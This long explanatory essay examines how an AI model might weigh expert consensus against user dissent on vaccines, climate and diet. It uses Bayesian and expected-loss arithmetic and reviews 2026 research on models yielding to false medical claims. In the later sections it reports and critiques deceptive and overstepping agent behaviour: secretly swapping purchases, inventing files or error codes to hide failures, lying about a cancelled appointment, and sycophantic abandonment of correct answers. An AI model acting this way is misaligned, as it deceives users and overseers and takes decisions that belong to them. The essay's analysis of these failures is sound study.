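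The 95% figure is only an illustration, and experts in some fields are right less often. But the calculation shows how an assistant could reasonably respond to a good reason to doubt the experts. It should lower its confidence in their answer from 95% to 83%, and it can tell the user why, but it shouldn't announce that the experts are wrong. Assistants will probably get better at reading studies, which would strengthen the ambitious claim, though it will be hard to establish that an assistant is right more than 95% of the time on questions where only the experts can check its answers.

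This objection mostly doesn't apply to the modest claim. An assistant that tells the parent the CDC's page is misleading is siding with the field against an agency. It has compared sources by checking who reviewed the research, whether new findings came before the change, and whether the agency would accept its own argument in other cases. Anderson thought laypeople could do much of this with a search engine, and her conditions for trusting a consensus don't require anyone to redo the science.

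Comparing sources still takes judgement, and a user may reject the sources the assistant picks. Siri calls the American Academy of Pediatrics a trade association that protects its members' profits. If the parent agrees with him, citing the academy again won't do much to persuade her. But the assistant can cite evidence that the academy had no part in, such as the study of Danish children, and ask what she thinks is wrong with it.

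The modest claim also lets the assistant notice if the CDC turns out to be right. If separate teams in several countries found more autism among vaccinated children, and other researchers failed to explain the result away, researchers in the field would start to change their minds. An assistant that follows the research should then change its answer, even if the academy and the WHO had not yet changed theirs.

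Nobody can appeal an assistant's answer in a private conversation, whereas people can take an agency to court if it gets the evidence wrong, as they did with the CDC. An assistant that contradicts an official body should therefore say so and name the studies it relies on, so that a parent can show them to her child's doctor.

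## How reliable expert consensus is, and how much a user's dissent should count

Most people who reject an expert view can name a time when experts were wrong. Doctors used to blame stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and their colleagues took about a decade to accept this. The man with high cholesterol could fairly ask why experts couldn't also be wrong about saturated fat. The answer depends on how often experts are wrong, and about what kinds of claims.

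### What happens when researchers test established practices

The best counts of how often expert consensus is wrong come from medicine, because researchers sometimes run trials of practices doctors already use. If patients do no better with a practice than with an older or simpler alternative, researchers call the result a medical reversal.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) looked for reversals in every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 363 tested an established practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and were inconclusive in the rest.

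*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered more journals and years. One of its examples is thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused harm, as 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse events such as skin damage, compared with 1% of the others.

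A third count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, covers cancer trials from 2009 to 2018. The three give very different rates, and the rate also depends on what you divide by:

| Source | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of a wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% of articles on any medical practice |
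| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% of all randomised trials |
| Oncology journals | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% of all randomised trials |

So somebody who distrusts doctors can quote 40%, somebody who trusts them can quote 4%, and both figures are genuine.

### Why these figures aren't the error rate of consensus

Trials take a lot of money and effort, so researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. The practices they test are therefore not a random sample. Editors of leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

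Suppose doctors use 1,000 established practices, and 100 of them don't work. Researchers test 50 of those 100 and 75 of the 900 that work. If every trial's result is correct, 50 of the 125 trials will be reversals. That is 40%, the same as Prasad's figure, although only 10% of the practices don't work.

The true rate could also be higher than the published rates suggest, because some useless practices have never been tested in a trial. We can't tell from the counts alone whether it is.

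A practice can also be established without an expert consensus behind it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that doctors, even just a few, used it outside a trial. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that many of the practices that fail were adopted long ago on little or no evidence. Few of them had nearly as much research behind them as the MMR vaccine has.

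A trial that overturns an established practice can be wrong too. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their 396 reversals against systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question. The reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%. The remaining practices had no review.

For *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), six observers judged in 2009 whether the main conclusions of 474 articles from 1945 to 1999 on cirrhosis and hepatitis still held. They rated 60% true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. This is a good reason not to trust a single study, including one a user cites, but it is weaker evidence about conclusions that dozens of studies support.

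When experts are wrong, that doesn't show the user's alternative is correct. A stroke patient who refused compression stockings because he preferred a herbal remedy would have been right about the stockings, but the trial gave no evidence that the remedy worked.

### How long strong recommendations last

Neuman and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by tracking every strong recommendation in a set of guidelines, whether or not anyone had retested it. According to the American College of Cardiology (2014), they compared 619 recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 with the next edition of each guideline. The new editions kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%.

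An omission doesn't mean that a recommendation was wrong, since a committee might drop advice that had become too obvious to state, and keeping a recommendation doesn't prove it right. But the new editions kept a larger share of the recommendations that had stronger evidence: 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion.

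Penn Today reports that new studies seldom explained a downgrade, and that many downgrades may have come from experts reading the existing research differently. This suggests that guidelines don't simply record the evidence, so an assistant that sees a difference between an older guideline and a newer one shouldn't assume that a new finding explains it.

Strong recommendations often rest on weak evidence. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology…*, reviewed 76 European and American heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Almost half of the recommendations (48.9%) were in the strongest class, but only 14.1% of all recommendations had the highest level of evidence, and 46.0% rested on expert opinion. The assistant should tell users how good the evidence is, because they can't judge that from hearing that "the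 guidelines strongly recommend" something.

### Claims that almost nobody in the field disputes

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

If he is right, the history of mistakes gives users no reason to doubt claims of this kind. But it is hard to check whether he is right. Nobody surveyed gastroenterologists in 1980 on whether they considered it a fact that acid and stress cause ulcers. Someone looking back can always say that agreement on a failed theory must have been below 95%, or that the field wasn't diverse enough. Many older scientific communities would fail the diversity condition, which leaves fewer and more recent cases to judge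 by.

Vickers's test still works as a rough guide. It resembles Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus. It also rules out most of what the reversal studies counted, because a surgeon may do an operation every week without being willing to call its benefit a fact.

### How climate, vaccines and diet compare

Climate scientists have measured their agreement more often than scientists in most other fields. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) rated 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans cause warming. Of the rest, 97% said that humans do.

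Critics object that this leaves out most of the papers, but scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. Papers on malaria, for example, rarely say that mosquitoes carry it. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) looked for dissent instead, and found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists, and 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts who responded said that the warming is mostly due to human activity. About three-quarters of the scientists invited didn't reply, so the survey alone might be misleading, but its result matches those of the literature reviews.

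The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates how sure it is on two scales. One is confidence, from very low to very high, which depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. The other is likelihood, which gives a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

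The IPCC's use of these terms shows how the case for human-caused warming has strengthened. In 2001 it thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely". In 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that humans were the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". It is less certain about other things, such as how much warming would follow if carbon dioxide doubled, for which its likely range is 2.5 to 4°C. A user who says scientists don't know exactly how hot it will get is therefore right.

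Medical reviewers mostly use a scale called GRADE, which has four levels:

- **High:** the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

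GRADE rates the certainty of evidence and doesn't count how many experts agree. Randomised trials normally start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as those in *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest*, which include a risk of bias, conflicting results, evidence that is only indirectly relevant, and too few patients for a precise estimate. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

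The 2021 Cochrane review of the MMR vaccine, by Di Pietrantonj and colleagues, pooled two cohort studies of about 1.2 million children, found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism, and rated the certainty "moderate". That rating covers only those two studies and their estimate of the size of any effect, though a parent might take it to mean that reviewers are only moderately sure. Researchers who conclude that vaccines don't cause autism also consider studies of other designs, other vaccines and other ingredients. There doesn't seem to be a survey of vaccine researchers as thorough as those of climate scientists, so an outsider has to judge their agreement from reviews and joint statements, and now has to allow for the CDC's dissent.

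Nutrition has the most mixed evidence of the three fields. Decades of controlled feeding studies have shown that saturated fat raises LDL, a finding about as secure as any in nutrition. It's much harder to learn how a food affects deaths from heart disease or cancer. Few people will stick to an assigned diet for twenty years, so researchers usually compare people who chose their own diets. People who eat less red meat also tend to smoke less and exercise more, and statistical corrections may not fully account for these differences.

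A 2019 dispute showed how far this can divide experts. In *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*, Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues used GRADE to write a guideline. Their panel suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they do now. The panel called this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, and three of its 14 members preferred a weak recommendation to eat less.

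Nutrition researchers at Harvard and elsewhere objected strongly, arguing that GRADE was developed with drug trials in mind and marks down the only kind of study that can follow people's diets for decades. They also pointed out that the panel's own reviews had linked eating less meat to slightly lower risks of disease and death, which could add up to many lives saved across a country. The panel's defenders replied that weak evidence doesn't become stronger because better evidence is hard to get.

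Much of this dispute was about the recommendation. Both sides had seen the same small associations but disagreed about whether such uncertain benefits justify asking people to give up food they enjoy. So the man with high cholesterol has a point if he says that "experts can't agree about meat", but he'd be wrong to say the same about whether butter raises his LDL.

### How far dissent should move an estimate

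An assistant can treat a user's dissent as evidence, and ask how much more probable that dissent would be if the claim were false. Write C for the claim and D for the user's dissent. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(C given D) = P(D given C) × P(C) / P(D)

P(not C given D) = P(D given not C) × P(not C) / P(D)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(D):

P(C given D) / P(not C given D) = (P(C) / P(not C)) × (P(D given C) / P(D given not C))

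The odds on the claim after hearing the user (the posterior odds) equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of this dissent if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

To use invented numbers, suppose the assistant gives a public claim a probability of 0.98, which is odds of 49 to 1. Suppose also that 15% of users would reject the claim if it were true, because they distrust the source or have read something persuasive, and that 20% would reject it if it were false, because a few more people would have noticed that something was wrong. A user's rejection then multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, which lowers them to 36.75 to 1 and the probability to about 0.97.

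The same dissent lowers the estimate more when the claim was less certain to begin with. An initial estimate of 0.60 would fall to 0.53. This is one reason to take disagreement about red meat more seriously than disagreement about whether humans are warming the climate.

Even the fall from 0.98 to 0.97 is probably too large. The assistant already knows from surveys roughly what share of adults think that vaccines cause autism. Once it has taken that share into account, meeting one of them gives it no new evidence. The user's confidence adds little, since people can be just as sure when they are wrong.

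If an assistant forgot this and updated on each conversation separately, counting 20 dissenting users as independent evidence would wrongly lower its estimate from 0.98 to 0.13. That calculation leaves out the users who didn't dissent, each of whom should raise the odds slightly, by a factor of 0.85/0.80. If 15 of every 100 users dissented, as the example predicts for a true claim, the full count would favour the claim.

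Some philosophers think disagreement should shake our confidence much more than this, but they usually mean disagreement between equals. David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. The parent and the world's vaccine researchers aren't equals on whether vaccines cause autism, though she may well be the better judge of what happened to her child after the last dose.

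### When the user knows something the experts don't

Private evidence can change an estimate substantially. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.90 chance that a drug suits a user, which is odds of 9 to 1. The user then says that he had a bad reaction to it. The chance of such a report is 0.05 if the drug suits him and 0.80 if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is 1/16, so the odds fall to 0.56 to 1 and the probability to 0.36.

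The user in this case hasn't contradicted any expert. If the trials showed that the drug suits 90% of people and not the other 10%, he has given the assistant good reason to think he is in the 10%. The assistant should now doubt that the drug suits him, but hardly change its view of whether it works for most people. What he should do also depends on how serious the reaction was and what he takes the drug for.

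A report like this counts for less if people would often make it anyway. The man with high cholesterol might say that statins, the usual drugs for lowering LDL, make his muscles ache. In a trial that Wood and colleagues published in 2020, 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects took a statin in some months, a placebo in others and no tablets in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 16.3 in the statin months, 15.4 in the placebo months and 8.0 in the months without tablets. The symptoms were real, but most of the increase in the statin months came from taking a tablet and expecting side effects.

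If people often report aches whether or not the statin causes them, his report is weaker evidence against the drug. Suppose the chance of the report is 0.40 if the statin suits him and 0.80 if it doesn't. The estimated probability that it suits him then falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. The assistant could learn more by asking when the aches started, whether they stopped when he stopped the tablets, and whether they came back when he started again.

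A user's private evidence also seldom supports as broad a conclusion as the user thinks. If a user eats butter every day for three months and his LDL stays the same, he learns something about his own body, although he may have changed other things that affect LDL. His result is very little evidence about how saturated fat affects other people.

### What should count for more than disagreement

A user can also bring public evidence. Suppose the parent sends the assistant a large, careful study that found more autism in vaccinated children. If there were no link, such a study might still find one 10% of the time through bias or chance. If there were a link, it might find it 80% of the time. Starting from 0.98, the study would lower the assistant's estimate to 0.86 that there is no link, and a second study that was truly independent would lower it to 0.43. (The actual research on the MMR vaccine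 justifies starting well above 0.98, and the estimate would then fall much less.)

That calculation assumes that the study is new and that the parent didn't go looking for one that agreed with her. If researchers run 30 independent studies of a harmless vaccine, and each has a 10% chance of finding a false link, the chance that at least one finds a link is 96%. A parent who searches for such a study will almost certainly find one, so finding it is almost no evidence that the vaccine does harm. The WHO committee had already considered 11 studies that reported a possible association. The assistant should check whether the reviewers have seen the parent's study and, if they have, what they said about it.

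Finding an error can matter as much as finding a study, and it doesn't always take an expert. Fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism spread after Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on 12 children in the Lancet in 1998. In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer began exposing problems with the research, and the Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. Deer then showed that the paper's descriptions of the children didn't match their medical records.

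An error in a study removes the support that study gave to a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If a claim has a probability of 0.98 and the faulty study had tripled its odds, discarding the study lowers the probability to 0.94. The drop is much larger when almost all the evidence depends on one dataset than when many separate studies support the claim.

A user may also notice that the research doesn't cover people like him. Perhaps the trials left out anyone over 80 and he is 84, or they left out people with kidney disease and he has it. His objection can be sound even if the researchers made no mistake, as long as they answered a slightly different question from the one he is asking. The assistant can usually check this by reading who took part.

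## Advice, tasks and actions that rest on the disputed claim

Suppose the assistant has read the research and thinks there is a 90% chance that the experts are right and that eating butter and fatty beef every week would harm the man with high cholesterol. To decide whether to write his meal plan, it also needs to know how bad each possible mistake would be and who would suffer from it.

### How much evidence is enough

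How much evidence you need before acting on a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compares a batch of belt buckles with a drug that may contain a poison. A modest sample might be enough to accept that the buckles are sound, but not that the drug is safe.

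Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A doctor about to give a child a polio vaccine needs to be surer that it contains no active virus than a vet about to give it to a monkey, so a single verdict of "accepted" can't suit them both. Rudner had already considered this answer. He thought a scientist who reports a probability still has to accept that the probability is correct, and can be wrong about that too.

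Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that such choices come up long before anyone announces a result. Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it harmless risks leaving people exposed.

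Jeffrey's approach suits an assistant that is answering a question, because the assistant can tell the user how likely something is. It doesn't work for actions such as canceling an appointment, which the assistant must either do or not do.

The stakes should affect how carefully the assistant checks, whether it raises a subject nobody asked about, and whether it stops to ask before acting, but not the probability it reports. An assistant that exaggerated vaccine safety because it feared parents would refuse vaccines would be doing what the CDC now accuses federal agencies of having done.

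So the same 0.9 can justify quite different conduct towards the man:

- If he asks whether his diet is bad for him, the assistant can say that it very probably is, and explain why.
- If he asks what he should eat, 0.9 is plenty for recommending less butter, because he'd lose little by cutting back if the experts turned out to be wrong.
- If he asks for a plan that ignores the standard advice, he has already chosen, and the assistant needs a better reason to get in his way than it needed to give advice.
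- If he asks it to order the food, he is also relying on it to buy what he asked for.

### The meal plan in numbers

When the man asks for his plan, the assistant could write it without comment, write it with one clear statement that it disagrees, or refuse. We can compare these with some invented losses. Say that eating this way costs him 10 if the experts are right and nothing if they are wrong. Say also that:

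- the statement persuades one user in five to change the plan, and costs 0.5 in annoyance
- refusing stops one user in five from eating this way, and costs 3 in lost help
- a user who gives up the butter for no good reason loses 2.

If the experts are right, four in five of the users who read the statement still follow the plan, for an average loss of 8, or 8.5 with the annoyance. If the experts are wrong, one user in five gives up butter needlessly, for an average loss of 0.4, or 0.9 with the annoyance. The other figures are calculated the same way.

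| Response | Loss if the experts are right | Loss if they are wrong | Expected loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help silently | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Help, with one clear statement | 8.5 | 0.9 | 7.74 |
| Refuse | 11 | 3.4 | 10.24 |

The last column weights the two losses by the chance p that the experts are right. Silent help has an expected loss of 10p, and help with the statement has an expected loss of 8.5p + 0.9(1 − p), which is lower whenever p is above 0.375. Telling the man what the experts think can therefore be worthwhile even if the assistant isn't confident that they're right.

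Refusing does worse than silent help here, even if the experts are certainly right. At p = 0.9, refusing would beat the statement only if it stopped more than about 48% of users. That seems unlikely, because anyone can find a recipe for steak with butter in seconds.

The least certain input is the assumption that the statement changes one plan in five, which depends on how well corrections work. But at p = 0.9 the statement is still worth making if it changes only about 6% of plans. Repeating it is much harder to justify. If each warning adds 0.5 in annoyance, a warning on each of the seven days adds 3.5, and together they would have to change about 54% of plans to do better than a single warning.

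Developers have reached similar conclusions without doing the calculation. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking for a business plan for a tobacco company. It approves of a reply that mentions the industry's heavy regulation and then sets out the plan, and disapproves of one that starts by asking the user for an ethical justification.

Anthropic also worries that training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might make Claude care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. A rule that put a heart warning on every recipe could have the same effect.

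### When the harm falls on somebody else

If the parent asks the assistant to cancel her child's MMR appointment, the same three responses are available, but some of the numbers change. We assume that going without the vaccine causes a harm of 50 if the experts are right, with 30 falling on the child and 20 on people the child might infect. If the experts are wrong and the assistant gets the child vaccinated anyway, we assume a harm of 60, because the child then runs the risk the parent was afraid of. We set p at 0.99, which is lower than the research on the MMR vaccine justifies, and keep the other numbers the same.

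The expected loss is then 49.5 for cancelling without comment, 40.2 for cancelling after a clear statement, and 42.7 for refusing. Refusing is now much better than cancelling without comment and almost as good as cancelling after a statement. It would be the best response if it stopped just over 25% of parents, compared with 48% in the meal-plan case.

The threshold falls because the harm at stake is five times as large, while the annoyance and lost help from refusing still exceed those from the statement by only 2.5. When enough is at stake, the choice depends almost entirely on which response gets more children vaccinated. Refusing may not stop many parents, since they can ring the clinic themselves in two minutes. It may also teach them not to mention vaccines to the assistant again, which the calculation leaves out.

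The calculation also adds up losses without regard to who bears them, but the man can choose to accept a risk to his own heart. Once the assistant has told him about that risk, his decision mostly settles the matter, much as informed refusal does in medicine.

The parent's agreement covers less, and paediatricians often call it "parental permission" because people can give full consent only for themselves. Parents have a lot of freedom to decide what is good for their children, but within limits. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about child labour, the US Supreme Court remarked that freedom of religion doesn't include the liberty to expose the community or the child to communicable disease.

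A mother who refuses the MMR vaccine for her child can't accept the risk of measles on behalf of strangers. Babies in the US normally have their first dose at 12 to 15 months, so a younger baby in a waiting room with her child depends on other people not having measles, and nobody has asked that baby's parents whether they accept the risk.

Care for others is now one of the five values in OpenAI's rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. In the parent's case, those affected include the parent, the child and the baby in the waiting room.

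The parent, not the assistant, has the authority to decide whether to cancel the appointment, and the clinic will cancel it if she phones. The assistant should tell her plainly what measles can do and what the studies found, ask whether her child has reacted badly to a vaccine before, and offer to move the appointment instead of cancelling it. If she still wants to cancel, doing as she asks is slightly better by the numbers, but a developer who thought an open refusal would stop a third of parents from cancelling could reasonably choose to have the assistant refuse.

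Some requests based on the same belief are much easier to decide. Sellers have promoted chlorine dioxide, an industrial bleach, as a cure for autism, and the US Food and Drug Administration has warned people not to drink it. If a parent who blames a vaccine for her son's autism asks the assistant to order some for him, it should decline and tell her why, since her permission doesn't make it reasonable to give a child bleach.

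### The letter to the newspaper

The climate user has read the assistant's explanation of the recent heat and still wants her letter arguing that the warming is natural.

The climate user was entitled to take the assistant's answer to her question as its own view, but she knows that the letter it drafts for her argues her case. Similarly, a defence lawyer who argues that her client is innocent isn't lying, even if she has private doubts, because everyone in court knows what her job is. The user has also explicitly asked for one side, which OpenAI requires so that the change of stance stays visible.

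Her readers haven't seen that conversation, but they know that a letters page prints opinions and that people who write in choose the facts that suit them, so a letter doesn't mislead them just by being one-sided. An invented statistic would mislead them, and so would a writer who falsely claims to be a retired climatologist. They would also be misled if one person sent forty letters under forty names, because they would take them for the views of forty people.

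True statements can mislead as well. The IPCC reported in 2013 that the surface had warmed by about 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, less than half the rate since 1951. A letter could quote that figure accurately but omit that a strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, so any trend starting there looks flat. Most readers of a local paper wouldn't notice the omission. The assistant should point out the problem to the user and either leave the figure out or mention the El Niño with it.

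She can truthfully say that the climate changed before there were factories and that El Niño made 2023 and 2024 hotter, but no honest selection of facts makes a strong case that the warming is natural. The assistant can write the best honest version and tell her, outside the letter, that it's weak. It could also mention that some papers won't print it. In 2013 Paul Thornton, who edited the letters page of the Los Angeles Times, wrote that he didn't run letters claiming there was no sign that humans had caused climate change. She might do better to argue that a particular climate policy costs too much, a judgement climate scientists can't settle for her.

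Inductive risk, the harm that could follow if a claim is wrong, matters for persuasive writing too. An editor will read a user's letter to the editor before it appears, other readers can answer it the following week, and few people will do anything differently because of it. Nobody checks a leaflet handed out at the school gate saying that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and a parent who believes it may leave a child unvaccinated. An assistant could reasonably write the letter and decline to write the leaflet.

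If the parent wants a note telling the school that her paediatrician advised against the vaccine, and he didn't, the assistant should refuse for a different reason. The school will rely on the note as a report of what a doctor said.

### When to confirm, decline or go ahead

OpenAI says its models should minimise irreversible actions when acting for someone, keep what they do in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises, while still completing the task.

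The man's grocery order raises few of these concerns. He can send the butter back or not eat it, and if the assistant has already explained the risk, it should just place the order. But nobody can recall the letter once the newspaper has it, so the assistant should show the climate user the final text and wait for her to approve it.

OpenAI's examples make similar distinctions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user has asked the assistant to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The assistant should ask once whether he wants to make an exception, and order the dessert if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask.

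That user made the rule himself, but the man with high cholesterol has never asked anyone to keep him away from butter. The assistant therefore has even less reason to question him every week.

Asking someone to confirm a purchase also doesn't inform him about the disputed claim behind it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature introduced on 13 November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with his face or fingerprint. These checks protect him from buying the wrong thing, but they don't include any information about LDL.

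### Whether it may quietly swap the butter

Suppose the assistant orders a spread low in saturated fat instead of butter and doesn't mention it. This looks excellent by the measure used for the meal plan. If nobody notices, the substitution changes every plan, so the loss is 0 if the experts are right and 2 if they are wrong. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.2, compared with 7.74 for the honest statement.

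A calculation that favors deceiving people about their shopping has gone wrong somewhere. We could add a penalty for deception, but it would have to be more than 7.54 to change the result, and it's hard to say why deceiving one man about a tub of spread should carry a penalty that large.

A developer sets the same policy for everyone, so if assistants swapped items whenever they thought they knew better, every user would have to check every order, including users who agree with the experts about everything. The man may also know something the assistant doesn't. Perhaps he is allergic to soya, which many spreads contain. He can say so if the assistant suggests the swap openly, but if it makes the swap in secret, he may not find out until he has a reaction.

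An assistant that makes even a harmless swap is making a decision that belongs to the user. Mowshowitz quotes a warning in OpenAI's new rules against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI lets the model raise things a user might have overlooked, but doesn't let it treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

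The limits on what agents may spend follow the same principle. In another example that Clubic reports, the assistant has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip. It mustn't exceed either limit, even if doing so would be better for the user. Benefit to the user doesn't justify changing what he eats, either.

Computer security researchers have arrived at a similar rule. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action an agent takes should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The rule is meant to stop agents from obeying commands that hackers hide in webpages or emails, but it would also rule out ordering a tub of spread that the user didn't request.

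The rule allows substitutions that the user has authorised. If he tells the assistant to follow a particular recipe, it can buy whatever the recipe lists. If he says "make it a bit healthier where you can", it can choose the spread, as long as it shows him what it changed. Infobae reports that OpenAI takes this approach to comparing job offers, where the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

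Deceiving the parent wouldn't protect her child, even though the risk to the child might seem to justify stronger action. If the assistant says it has cancelled the appointment but leaves it in place, the parent still won't take her child to the clinic. The slot goes to waste, and when the clinic rings to ask where they are, she learns that the assistant lied to her about vaccines.

Agents sometimes substitute things in secret, though usually to hide a failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 language models on tasks that something in their environment obstructed. The agents typically guessed results, replaced sources they couldn't reach with others, or made up files, and didn't report it. Instructing them not to do this helped only slightly. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents also do this to users whose beliefs they think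 are false, but developers shouldn't assume that a written rule will prevent it. A list of the agent's purchases taken from the shop's records would be a better safeguard than the agent's own account.

Badly designed rules can make the problem worse. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, describes agents whose instructions conflicted so that no honest reply could satisfy them all. The agents made up details such as error codes, and once they had started, they kept doing it. A health company could easily create this situation by telling its assistant never to help anyone skip a vaccine and never to admit to the rule. When the parent asks it to cancel the appointment, the assistant might tell her that the clinic's booking system is down.

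Clubic gives an example of what OpenAI wants instead. A user tells the assistant to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The assistant mustn't invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. An assistant that won't cancel a vaccination can likewise tell the parent that it has decided not to do this and why, confirm that the appointment still stands, and give her the clinic's phone number.

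## What assistants do when users push back

A parent asks an assistant whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and it correctly says no. She replies that she is a doctor and knows the vaccine does. The assistant may repeat its answer, soften it or drop it, and researchers have spent much of 2026 measuring which of these happens.

### Giving up a correct answer

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large test based on 500 medical questions with known answers, taken from US National Institutes of Health websites. A language model wrote a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked it. In half of the trials, the user included the false claim in the first question. In the other half, the model answered first and the user contradicted it.

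The researchers also varied whether the user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, whether the user cited evidence (all of it made up), and whether the model's instructions included the correct answer. They ran every combination ten times on five open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

The models adopted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came in the first question, and in 6.99% when the user contradicted an answer that had been correct. The averages hide large differences between models:

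| Model | False claim in the first question | User contradicts a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.15% | 2.69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.37% | 8.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84% | 9.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.50% | 14.12% |

(GPT-OSS also judged all the answers, including its own. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480.)

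Contradiction does not always work better than a false premise. SycEval, a 2025 study that used questions from the same collection but tested three commercial models, found the reverse. The two columns also measure slightly different things, because the second excludes trials in which the model's first answer was wrong.

Fake evidence in a user's first question made the models more likely to give in. They gave in 1.99% of the time with no source, 2.53% with one fake article and 3.08% with a fake expert consensus. When the user presented fake evidence after the model had answered, it mostly had the opposite effect. The average rate fell from 8.69% with no source to 6.63% with one fake article and 5.67% with a fake expert consensus.

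Claiming to be a physician raised the rate after a contradiction from 5.05% for laypeople to 9.01%. The rate was higher for medical students (8.15%) than for nurses (5.77%), which makes little sense as a judgement of expertise. It's often reasonable to give weight to what a doctor says, but an assistant can't check that the user is one.

Ignorance of the correct answer explains only part of this. When the researchers put that answer in the model's instructions, the rate after a contradiction fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. The rate when the false claim came in the first question fell much further, from 3.73% to 1.34%.

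Ping and colleagues studied 235,765 passages of reasoning that two of the models wrote before replying. The correct answer was visible to the model in all of these trials. Another model sorted each sentence by whether it discussed the medical facts, the model's own earlier answer, or the user's claim and credibility. After a contradiction, the models gave in less than 2% of the time when very little of their reasoning discussed their own earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when more than 40% of it did.

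The traces also suggest why fake evidence backfired. Models spent 24.1% of their reasoning on assessing the user's claim and evidence when these came as a challenge, compared with 18.2% when they came with the question. In one trial where they came with the question, Qwen3 did not identify a citation as fake and invented an author and a study method for it.

These are only correlations. A model that is already going to give in may write more about its own supposed mistakes, so the self-doubt could be a result of giving in rather than its cause. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

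### Hedging as a form of agreement

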